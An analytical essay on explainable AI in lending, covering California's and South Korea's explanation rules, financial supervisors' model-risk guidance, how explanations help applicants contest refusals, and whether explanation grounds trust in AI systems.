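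The rules cover technology other than AI, even a spreadsheet, if it replaces human decision-making. The loan formula would therefore qualify once a computer used it to refuse people automatically. Human review exempts a decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. An employee who approves every refusal unread would not meet these conditions. If the reviewer did meet them, the applicant would have no right to an explanation under these rules.

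An applicant who asks must receive plain-language explanations of three matters. One is "the specific purpose for which the business used" the technology with respect to her. Another is "information about the logic", which must enable her to understand how the technology processed her personal information to generate its output. The last is the outcome, including how the business used the output, whether anything else counted, and what part any human played. An answer for the refused loan might read:

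> We used a credit score to decide whether to give you an unsecured consumer loan. The score starts at 500. Your income added 60 points, your missed payment took away 60, and your four years at your address added 20, so you scored 520. Our system refuses every application below 560. It used no other information, and no employee reviewed the decision.

This is a far better explanation than the Regulation B notice, but "purpose" has a narrow meaning here. The agency bans generic descriptions such as "to make a significant decision" because they do not identify the specific decision. A lender can comply by naming the loan decision, without telling the applicant why it wanted a score or why it chose 560.

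Much of that reasoning belongs in a risk assessment, which a business must write before it starts using the technology for significant decisions. The assessment must weigh the risks to consumers' privacy against the benefits. It must also record a specific purpose, the minimum personal information needed for that purpose, and the logic of the technology, including any assumptions or limitations. The lender would have to consider whether it needed address histories. If the agency or the state's attorney general demands the assessment, the business must provide it within 30 days. The assessment resembles the impact statement that Selbst and Barocas proposed, except that the applicant has no right to see it.

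The business must also give people a notice before it uses the technology on them. The National Law Review reports that the final rules dropped an earlier requirement to include the logic in this notice. The business must still explain in the notice how the technology processes personal information to make the decision and which categories of information affect the output, so the difference may be small in practice.

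A business may leave trade secrets out of its explanation of the logic and the outcome, but not out of its explanation of the purpose. The lender could perhaps withhold the 2, the −60 and the 5, but it could not claim that its purpose in using the score was secret. Unlike EU law, the regulations do not refer disputed secrets to a court or regulator to weigh in each case, so the business makes the first judgment.

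California's rules may matter less for ordinary loans because the California Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. Lenders hold a great deal of such information. Many loan applicants may therefore have to rely on Regulation B, while people rejected by an employer or landlord get California's fuller explanation.

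### South Korea: criteria and principles

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under its general principles, people significantly affected by an AI system should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind the system's final result. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening, must also draw up and carry out a plan to explain the result and the main criteria the system used, and to outline the data behind it.

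This is mostly the technical reading. "Principles" could be stretched to cover the lender's reasons for counting missed payments, but the more specific duty does not mention the system's purpose or the reasons for using it. The outline of training data is a useful addition because an applicant who had recently moved to the country might learn from it that the lender had trained its model only on long-term residents.

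Both Korean provisions apply only as far as an explanation is technically feasible, and the general principle adds that it must be reasonable. A lender that uses a large neural network could therefore argue that it has explained as much as is feasible. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice refused to let complexity excuse a controller from explaining its decisions, so a Korean applicant may have a weaker claim than an Austrian one against the same model.

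### Explanations for supervisors and validators

Bank and insurance supervisors also want explanations so that they can judge whether to trust a model's results. If a credit model underestimates how many borrowers will default, a bank may lend too much and hold too little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its authors' own views, says a supervisor is unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand.

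They define explainability as answering "why did the model produce this output?" and interpretability as answering how it did so, and they note that NIST reverses the two terms. Their "why" is still mainly about the model's behaviour. They address the model's purpose when they discuss validation, in which people who did not develop the model check that it is sound and suitable for its intended use.

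Few national authorities had guidelines on managing model risk, and most of the guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed did not mention explainability, though it was implicit in their other requirements. A board cannot challenge a model it does not understand, and a validator cannot easily judge whether an opaque model is conceptually sound. The guidelines also require closer scrutiny of riskier models, and complexity makes a model riskier, so explainability matters most for the models that lack it, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark.

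Authorities disagreed about models that banks buy from other companies. American guidance let a bank rely more on testing how the outputs respond to changed inputs and on comparing the model with others. Japanese guidance accepted validation based on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates was the strictest, telling firms to treat a third-party model they did not fully understand as unfit for purpose. In a British survey that the paper cites, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

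### When an unexplained model might be acceptable

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would prefer readable models as a starting point. For critical activities, supervisors could require either a model that is explainable by design or good enough techniques for explaining a black box, probably several together. Developers who chose a complex model would have to show how much better it performed than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios.

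They would then allow exceptions. A bank could use a model that fell somewhat short of the standard for explainability if its performance was "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The gap in explainability would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. The bank would also need safeguards:

- frequent tests, some of them by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results;
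- continuous monitoring of its outputs, with better control of data and more human oversight;
- "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions, for instance if a lender's approval rate suddenly doubled;
- for uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, readiness to stop using the model quickly once a flaw appears.

This is more demanding than the European expert group's fallback for black boxes, which applied whether or not the black box was better than a readable model. Proving that a black box is better is difficult because a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its records can show that a network is better at choosing among accepted borrowers, but they provide little evidence about the applicants it refused, who have the most reason to want an explanation.

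Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that help set a bank's own capital requirement. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or limiting how far such a model can reduce the requirement. International rules already include such a limit, called an output floor. Supervisors base a bank's capital requirement on its risk-weighted assets. Suppose these come to 100 million euros under the standard method and 60 million under the bank's model. With a floor of 72.5%, the bank must use 72.5 million, so at a capital requirement of 8% it needs 5.8 million euros of capital instead of 4.8 million. If supervisors set a floor of 85% for poorly explained models, it would need 6.8 million.

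That extra million is a sensible allowance for uncertainty about the model. It protects depositors if the model is wrong, and it can be calculated without knowing how the model works internally, but it does not help a refused applicant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recognise that existing guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to customers, and they want supervisors to add it, along with simple explanations and channels for complaints.

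A July 2025 paper from the international association of insurance supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, sets out similar options for supervisors. An insurer might use a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional, more readable one, which still sets the premium. It might have to use Shapley values or LIME alongside a complex model. Where the risk is high or those tools are too limited, the insurer should consider a simpler model. Where it cannot reach the desired level of explainability, it should consider guardrails and human oversight. The association expects auditors and supervisors to need more technical detail than policyholders.

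### Canada's guideline on model risk

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes a similarly flexible approach in its own guidance. OSFI released the final text on 11 September 2025, according to the law firm Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated financial institutions.

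OSFI's *Guideline E-23* starts with purpose. The people responsible for a model must state a well-defined purpose for it, including its scope and how the institution will use its outputs. For AI, they should also consider how much explainability they need and whether a "black box" calls for other controls. The required level of explainability can vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the applicable regulations and its potential impact on customers. A reviewer who is independent of the developers then assesses the model, and may evaluate whether its workings are explainable enough for the intended use. (According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, OSFI's earlier draft had expected validation to ensure that relevant stakeholders could understand the model, which sounds stricter.)

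The institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if "compensating mitigants are in place". The guideline's examples of limits and controls include narrowing the model's use, monitoring it more closely, making its estimates more conservative, setting aside capital for losses, and planning for its failure. A Canadian lender with an opaque neural network might restrict it to loans under 5,000 dollars, check its results every month, and keep the old loan formula ready as a replacement.

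Instead of using mitigants, the institution may approve the model if the people involved in running and governing it provide a "justification" for using it despite its weaknesses. This justification covers the model, not individual decisions about borrowers, and the guideline sets no standard for how good it must be. Read literally, the guideline could allow a persuasive written justification to replace a safeguard. The institution's own risk limits and OSFI's supervision should make that harder, but much will depend on how closely OSFI reviews these justifications.

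The refused applicant has almost no part in this process. OSFI wants institutions to communicate explanations to "the appropriate stakeholders", but it defines a model stakeholder as someone involved in the model's life cycle, use or governance, such as its developers, users or the legal team, which excludes the applicant.

A bank could therefore satisfy its supervisor with a model that it cannot explain to an applicant, but it would still have to meet any duty it owes the applicant directly. The commentary on Regulation B has no exception for models with good safeguards, so an American bank whose supervisor approved an opaque credit model would still have to identify the factors that counted against each applicant it refused.

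## Whether an explanation lets a person contest a decision

A list of factors is of little use to a refused applicant unless she can act on it. The OECD's principle, the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and BEUC's proposals all rest partly on the idea that people need explanations to challenge decisions.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, adjusting their behaviour to them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. The interest is strongest where an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it. On her account, this interest supports a right to explanation if explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, without unacceptable drawbacks.

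She thinks people need to know the relevant rule, and the main reasons for it or for applying it, to hold a lender to account. This is closer to a purpose-level explanation or a justification than to a list of SHAP contributions. Knowing the general rule helped people contest decisions made under an Australian scheme for detecting welfare fraud. The scheme averaged each person's yearly income over the whole year, so someone who earned 24,000 dollars in six months and claimed benefits for the other six seemed to have earned 2,000 dollars a month while on benefits. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without a detailed explanation of their own case.

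Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence of wrongdoing would be enough without an explanation. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have complained, because a layperson cannot easily tell why a feature is objectionable without knowing why the employer thinks it relevant. The case supports her proposal for free expert help at least as well as it supports the need for explanations, since a lawyer was able to complain without an explanation.

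Cordasco and Véliz reply in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that this interest alone cannot justify a general right to explanation. They argue that when decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go, explanations that people can rely on and check make decisions less accurate. This argument applies less to our lender, which decided in advance to predict who will fall three months behind.

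### Changing one's circumstances or challenging the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that counterfactuals help people contest decisions. A company may hold tens of thousands of records about someone, any of which could be wrong. If a lender tells an applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, she knows to check the lender's figure for her income, and she can do this without knowing why the model counts income.

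They also describe using counterfactuals to show people what to change before they apply again, which is called recourse. A person seeking recourse accepts the decision and changes her circumstances to get a new one, whereas a person contesting the decision argues that it was wrong. The applicant might look for a better-paid job if the missed payment is really hers, but she should not have to earn 20,000 euros more to make up for another customer's missed payment.

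Recourse and contestation often require different counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by Huang and Grote, points out that recourse depends on features people can change, while contestation often depends on features they cannot easily change, such as race or age. "You would have got an interview if you were three years younger" is useless as advice but might be evidence of discrimination.

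### What makes a decision wrong

A person who contests a decision needs some standard by which it is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two such standards and compare the actual decision with each. In their notation, 1 means that the lender grants the loan and 0 that it refuses:

- The **normatively correct decision** is d* = y, where y is 1 if the person will in fact repay and 0 if she will not.
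- The **epistemically correct decision** is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for her true features, p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is the threshold the lender has chosen.
- The **actual decision** is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ stands for the features on file, and p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability.

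"Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, and "normative" refers here only to the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay.

Our lender wants no more than one borrower in ten to fall behind, so τ is 0.9. It accepts applicants whose p̂ is at least τ, which means a score of 560 or more. About one in six borrowers who score 520 fall behind, so their p̂ is about 0.83 and the lender refuses them. About five of every six people refused at that score would have kept up their payments, and by the normative standard those refusals are wrong. By the epistemic standard all six may be right, because nobody could tell from the three inputs which of them would fall behind.

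### Errors somewhere nearby

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find grounds to challenge a decision by comparing its explanation with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this on a German credit dataset. Their decision tree refused one person a loan of 1,344 but would have granted a loan of 1,382. Asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances, so this is clearly an error in the tree.

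However, the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. The model decides the person's case x and the counterfactual x′ differently, so d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x′). If the two cases are similar enough to deserve the same decision, then d(x) = d(x′). In that case d̂ is wrong about x or x′, but we can't tell which from this alone. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "somewhere contestable", meaning that the model decides wrongly in at least one case within a small distance of the person's own, though it may have decided her own case correctly.

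They prove similar results for LIME and Anchors and illustrate all three with an artificial model. Suppose a single number x between 0 and 1 describes each person and equals their true probability of repaying, and τ is 0.5. The lender should accept everyone with x above 0.5. A bad model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it accepts people with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

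| Method | Person | What looks wrong | Where the error is | Decision about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | x = 0.2, refused | The model accepts people just above 0.25, who are very similar | The approvals just above 0.25 | Correct |
| LIME | x = 0.6, accepted | A higher x lowers the estimate | The estimates, such as 0.9 instead of 0.55 at x = 0.55 | Correct |
| Anchors | x = 0.55, accepted | The rule "accept between 0.25 and 0.75" includes people below 0.5 | The approvals below 0.5, such as at x = 0.49 | Correct |

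LIME gives the weakest grounds of the three. Between 0.5 and 0.7 the model's estimates are nearly all wrong, but every decision is right.

The result for Anchors has an exception that the example does not show. The intuition in the example is that the lender should refuse everyone below 0.5, which does not cover the person at 0.55. If a correct rule of this kind did cover her and the model's decision contradicted it, the decision would be wrong. But she could show this from the rule and the decision alone, without Anchors.

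All of this assumes that people's intuitions are correct, and often they are not. Any cutoff separates some people who are almost identical. Suppose two applicants each have one missed payment and four years at the same address, but one earns 49,500 euros and scores 559, while the other earns 50,000 and scores 560. The lender does nothing wrong by its own standards when it refuses the first and accepts the second.

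The German tree was also a very poor model. It classified 68% of the people in the test data correctly, whereas accepting everyone would have been correct for 70%. Even so, the counterfactual could not show that this particular refusal was wrong.

### A wrong record

Freiesleben and colleagues then describe three kinds of evidence that they think should lead a lender to reverse a refusal. The simplest is evidence of an error in the applicant's file.

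Suppose again that the missed payment belongs to another customer, so that it appears in the file x̃ but not among her true features x. The lender's formula gives 520 points for x̃ and 580 for x, so d̂(x̃) = 0 and d̂(x) = 1. If the model is correct, the refusal is epistemically wrong. That condition sounds demanding, but the lender could hardly defend the refusal by arguing that its own model gives wrong answers. (The model only has to be right about her corrected details, so the proof needs less than Freiesleben and colleagues assume.)

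Smaller errors may not change the outcome. If she earned 35,000 euros and the file said 30,000, correcting the file would raise her score to 530 and the lender would still refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see their data and to try a limited number of alternative inputs in the model.

### An equally accurate model that disagrees

Training depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the starting weights, so it can produce different models that predict equally well overall. Researchers call such a group of models a Rashomon set, and they call disagreement within it about individual people predictive multiplicity. For example, the lender's model might put the applicant's risk of falling behind at one in six, while an equally accurate model puts it at one in twelve, low enough for the lender to accept her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon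 Set* (2026) cites work in which Black and colleagues call this a "crisis of justifiability".

Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 30 would accept her while 70 would refuse her. If the correct decision is to accept, 70 models are wrong about her, and if it is to refuse, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random from the set has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this in general. The chance of an error is at least the smaller of the two shares:

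P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

This is a good reason to look at her case again, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than they suggest. The smaller share can never exceed one half, so the bound alone cannot show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. The bound also applies to a model that the lender has not yet picked. Once the lender has picked one and refused her, the refusal is either right or wrong, and the 30% is not the probability that it is wrong. The lender could reasonably answer that most of its models would also refuse her.

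Finding one model that accepts the applicant proves even less, because a lender that trains enough models will probably find one. The proportion of models that accept her is more informative, provided the lender draws the models at random and without regard to her data, as Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) makes the related proposal that providers use "individual conflict ratios" to measure how much models' predictions about a person conflict.

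Models may also disagree less often than the theory allows. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that many similarly accurate models for predicting reoffending could exist without disagreeing severely about individuals, and that giving each prisoner the lowest risk among the models effectively remedied arbitrary predictions. A lender that did the same would accept anyone whom even one model favoured. It would approve more loans, some of which would go bad, and the number of approvals would depend partly on how many models it had trained.

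### Evidence the model did not have

Now suppose that the missed payment is hers and that every good model would refuse her. She wants to borrow 5,000 euros and has 15,000 in savings, but the formula doesn't include savings. If 49 in 50 borrowers with her features and that much in savings repay, the refusal is right given the lender's three inputs but wrong once savings are included. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence. In symbols, d_X(x) = 0 but d_{X,E}(x, e) = 1, where X is the set of original features, E is savings, and x and e are her values for them.

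They regard it as the strongest of their three grounds because it comes closest to showing whether she will repay. They defend it with the philosophical principle of total evidence, under which beliefs should take account of all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that giving an ideal model more evidence does not increase its wrong decisions on average.

The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. If a lender with a threshold of 0.9 has 100 applicants, each with a 92% chance of repaying, it accepts all of them and makes 8 mistakes. Suppose it then learns something that divides them into 50 people with a 98% chance and 50 with an 86% chance. It accepts the first 50, one of whom does not repay. It refuses the other 50, 43 of whom would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 8 to 44.

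If the lender earns 300 euros on each repaid loan and loses 2,700 on each bad one, its profit still rises from 6,000 euros to 12,000. By its own standards, it therefore has good reason to look at new evidence, at least when this costs little. An applicant will usually offer only evidence that helps her.

In practice, the lender may have no data on how borrowers with large savings behave, so the applicant has to persuade someone that her savings matter enough to change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation.

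### What each explanation would reveal

Each kind of explanation would help her find some of this evidence:

| Evidence | Technical explanation | Purpose-level explanation | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly recorded missed payment | Reveals it if it mentions the payment | Does not reveal it | Reveals it if it states the facts the lender relied on |
| Equally accurate model that would accept her | Does not reveal it | Might mention that the lender tested other models, but not their results for her | Does not reveal it |
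| Savings the model did not consider | Lets her notice that savings are missing, if it lists every input | Tells her why they would be relevant | Tells her which conclusion they have to overcome |

A copy of her file would reveal the wrong record more reliably than any of the three explanations. She could learn about the other models only if the lender trained them and reported the results. The purpose-level explanation is most useful for an objection based on her savings. If the lender has told her it wants to know whether she will fall three months behind within two years, she can argue that having enough money to cover the whole loan is directly relevant.

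### Grounds for a review

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactuals, but their standard for contestation is lower. They require information to show only a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision. The German applicant's counterfactual could well meet that standard. A model that refuses 1,344 and grants 1,382 gives someone a good reason to look at the file, although not necessarily to grant the loan.

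They agree with Freiesleben and colleagues about errors in records. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records give the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it mentioned that ratio, so the bank would do better to ask the applicant to check her record.

They give counterfactuals a larger role in discrimination cases. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough reason to demand that an employer reconsider, even if a smaller change would also have led to an interview. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly set these cases aside because they focus on whether predictions are accurate, and a discriminatory model can be accurate.

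Finding the right counterfactual may take many tests, however. Changing only a person's race or only their sex might make no difference, while changing both would reverse the decision. If each trait has only two values, checking every combination of changes takes three tests for two traits and 31 for five.

Another of their examples resembles the savings case. A hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient will develop chronic fatigue, because vegan diets are often low in iron. He has thalassaemia, which in his case makes too much iron more likely than too little. From the counterfactual "if you were not vegan", he can see which pattern the model relied on and explain why it does not apply to him. The counterfactual is useful here in a way the theorems do not capture, though he needs some medical knowledge to use it.

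Huang and Grote also assume that the lender and the applicant have opposing interests, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues mainly consider lenders that want to correct their mistakes. To stop a lender from picking only the counterfactuals that suit it, Huang and Grote would let the applicant test a limited number of her own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law.

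The limit is necessary because queries can reveal private data or the model itself. If the lender's system returned exact scores, someone could work out the whole loan formula with four well-chosen queries.

### Explanation without evidence

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a similar right to test a system. People would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access, and could then send up to 50 queries to the version of the model used to decide their case. Stewart argues that an explanation is of little use in a dispute if the person cannot check it.

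Stewart examined 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation seemed to make little difference. Among challengers with access, 94% of those who had received detailed explanations succeeded, as did 94% of those who had received none. All four challengers who had detailed explanations but no access lost.

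These figures cannot show that access caused the successes, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers may turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a case looks strong. Stewart also coded every case alone, and counted borderline cases as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to manage this, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case.

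Even so, the four failures fit the loan example. An applicant who knows that a missed payment lowered her score by 60 points still has to prove that the payment was not hers. Vredenburgh had the reverse worry about Behm, that people may have evidence but not understand its importance.

A person with both an explanation and evidence still needs someone to hear the challenge. Vredenburgh notes that someone refused state benefits cannot use an explanation to overturn the refusal without an appeals process. EU law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but laws can also block challenges. In all six of Stewart's cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access to evidence but lost because American law shielded the platforms from liability.

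### The lender's own standards

Freiesleben and colleagues hold lenders to standards that the lenders chose. This helps an applicant negotiate, because she does not have to persuade the lender to adopt new values. If she proves that the missed payment belongs to someone else, she is asking the lender to apply its own rule correctly.

She cannot use the framework to argue that the rule is bad. If she thinks it unfair to refuse a group in which five in six people would repay, she is objecting to the 0.9 threshold, which is fixed in the framework. The lender's use of addresses is also fixed, so she cannot use the framework to object to that either. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but they deliberately leave those grounds to other work.

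Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* criticizes governments' use of counterfactuals on related grounds. A child protection agency might tell parents what they must do to keep their child, such as move house or start mental health treatment. The parents gain some power over the outcome, but only by obeying a system whose reasons they cannot examine. The explanation also presents the parents as the problem and leaves the agency's criteria unquestioned.

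Pamuk argues that governments should justify the whole system to the public, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that people set through politics. A private lender owes the public less justification, but legislators already set some of its standards, such as which data it may use. A purpose-level explanation could help people argue for changing those standards, even if it did nothing to reverse the lender's decision to refuse the applicant.

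## Whether explanation gives grounds for trust

An applicant who never contests a refusal may still want to know whether to trust the score behind it, and so may the loan officer who uses it. The European expert group wrote in 2019 that explicability is "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust" in AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Peeking into the Black Box*, an article on a software company's website, takes this to mean that understanding AI systems will enable people to trust them. The argument behind such statements runs roughly as follows:

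1. People should use an AI system only if they can trust it.
2. They can trust it only if they understand it.
3. They can understand it only if someone can explain it to them.
4. So people should use only AI systems that someone can explain.

A weaker third premise, that explanations give understanding, would be easier to defend, but the conclusion would no longer follow. A loan officer who has worked with a score for ten years may know which applicants it is wrong about, even though nobody has explained the score to her.

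### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) illustrates the difference with Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients very likely trusted her even though she was not trustworthy. Relying on something means expecting it to keep performing as it should, and experimenters often measure reliance by how frequently people follow an AI system's advice.

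Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, define trustworthiness for software. A system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if

- (a) the system works properly in that context, and
- (b) the person would be justified in believing this if she came to believe it.

"Works properly" can include being fair, even if the specification doesn't mention fairness. On this definition, a credit model that works properly can be trustworthy to the analyst who tested it but not to an applicant who knows nothing about it. Kästner and colleagues argue that accurate explanations can help with (b) by giving someone a justification for believing that the system works.

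They also point out that people want trust for different reasons. A company may want customers to trust its product whether or not it deserves trust, while legislators presumably want people to trust only systems that work. An explanation that reveals a fault should reduce trust, which would disappoint the company but not the legislators. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, researchers who try to get people to trust AI tend to neglect how explanations can help people spot wrong predictions.

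Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications. The model is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20, and she can follow it or overrule it each time. The invented figures below show three ways this could go:

| | Follows the model when it is right | Follows it when it is wrong | Agrees with the model | Decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 | 76 |
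| Persuasive explanations | 70 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 84 | 76 |
| Informative explanations | 70 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 72 | 88 |

Only the informative explanations improved decisions, but a researcher who measured agreement alone would conclude that they had achieved nothing and that the persuasive ones had increased trust.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers think trust is more than reliance. We feel betrayed when a friend reveals our secret, but only disappointed when the car won't start. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as the other party's goodwill or responsibility. They report that critics such as Ryan and Hatherley think AI has neither, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it. Some critics add that talk of trusting AI is harmful because it helps developers shift responsibility onto their products.

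If these critics are right, premise 1 rules out every AI system, however well anyone can explain it. But Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend an account on which AI itself can be trustworthy. On another account, trusting something just means judging that it will probably do what one wants, which requires no goodwill. Critics reply that this is only reliance. Even if they are right, well-founded reliance would be enough for most of what policymakers want.

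Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, avoids the problem by asking people to trust a socio-technical system rather than the model alone. This system includes the people who build and run the model and the institutions that check it. To be trustworthy, it must be competent and responsive to people's interests and values. A lender can take these into account in a way that a formula cannot. von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, similarly recommends making the context around AI trustworthy, and not just the technology.

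If the applicant has to trust the lender, an explanation of why the lender uses the score is more relevant than an explanation of how many points a missed payment takes off.

### AlgorithmWatch's criticism of "trustworthy AI"

The expert group's 2018 draft did not make clear whom or what people were supposed to trust. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and members of a Swiss research task force raised this in their response to the consultation. The response's principal author, Loi, asked in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* whether AI itself, the people behind it, or both were supposed to be trustworthy. Loi also asked what "trustworthy" added to "reliable" or "ethical", and why a code for trustworthy AI was better than an ordinary code of ethics.

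If the lender retrains its model on new loans, it is also unclear whether a borrower who trusted the old model has any reason to trust the new one. Other guidelines are also inconsistent about trust. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, notes that the Asilomar principles refer to trust among AI researchers and developers, while other guidelines call for developers, designers and others to be trustworthy.

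Loi's most interesting objection is to the draft's emphasis on transparency. Trusting someone arguably means being willing to rely on them without checking what they do. Most people who use AI because they trust it will not ask many questions about it. Loi still saw a complementary role for transparency. On this view, an applicant who wants to see the lender's calculations may be looking for a substitute for trust.

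### Whether trust requires understanding

People often trust what they do not understand. Cheon gives the example of pills whose mechanism is unknown. If tests have shown that the pills are safe and effective, and we know when to take them, nobody needs to explain how they work.

In 2025 philosophers debated whether the same is true of AI. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, but that the kinds appropriate for AI do not. Fan replies that it is not appropriate to trust opaque systems at all. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sides with Baron, who claims that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have sound inductive evidence for it, such as a long record of correct results. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) suggests almost the reverse of premise 2, that people may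 need trust precisely because explanation is difficult.

Cheon accepts the point about pills but denies that it applies to decisions about people, because applicants expect a lender to be fair. A lender's model could predict defaults very accurately and still rely on something it should not, and nobody can tell what an opaque model based its decision on. Cheon concludes that a lender needs explicability to deserve applicants' trust, even if its model is reliable.

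This is probably the best defence of premise 2, but it shows only that somebody has to be able to examine the model. Patients do not read the clinical trials of their pills, and Cheon says that pills are trustworthy partly because of the system for testing them. An applicant could likewise have good reason to trust a lender whose model a competent auditor had examined for unfairness, even if she did not understand the model at all. Cheon wants explanations to go to the applicant as well, but the argument from fairness supports explanations for auditors at least as strongly.

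### Trusting the person who uses the system

Loi later developed the idea that trust means not checking. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, argue that explainability fosters trust only if it does two things. It must justify the belief that a system is trustworthy, and because of that belief it must lead people to monitor the system less. They describe four doctors who use the same diagnostic AI:

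| | Monitors the AI little | Monitors the AI closely |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified belief that it is trustworthy** | Has used it many times, and knows its error patterns | Thinks it works well if someone catches the obvious errors |
| **No such belief** | Likes its interface and has heard good things from colleagues | Started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

Only the first doctor trusts the AI in Ferrario and Loi's full sense. They doubt that explanations could create this kind of trust. An explanation of one diagnosis does not show how often the AI is right, which testing can establish without explanations. And a doctor who uses explanations to check suspicious diagnoses is monitoring the AI, which is the opposite of trusting it.

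Explanations might help patients trust the doctor and the AI together. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about an image of a skin lesion. She hesitates to overrule it because it is, on average, more accurate than doctors with her experience. An explanation tool then shows that the parts of the image that most influenced the AI are far from the lesion, so she follows her own judgment. The patient has more reason to trust the two together because the dermatologist did not fully trust the AI.

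The lender's applicants could benefit in the same way if loan officers used explanations to catch the model's mistakes. Ferrario and Loi call explainability a "meaningful proxy" for the reliability of a doctor and an AI working together, since data on how well such pairs perform are hard to get. Whether it is a good proxy depends on whether people make better decisions with explanations, which researchers can test.

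### Experiments before 2025

Early results gave little support to the idea that explanations reliably increase trust. Kästner and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec and colleagues in which too much information eroded trust, and another by Papenmeier and colleagues in which explanations had no effect or reduced it. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues reported from a small study that explanations with no real content could produce about as much trust as genuine ones. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) found that many papers on AI ethics assumed that explainability builds trust, but few discussed whether the explanations were accurate.

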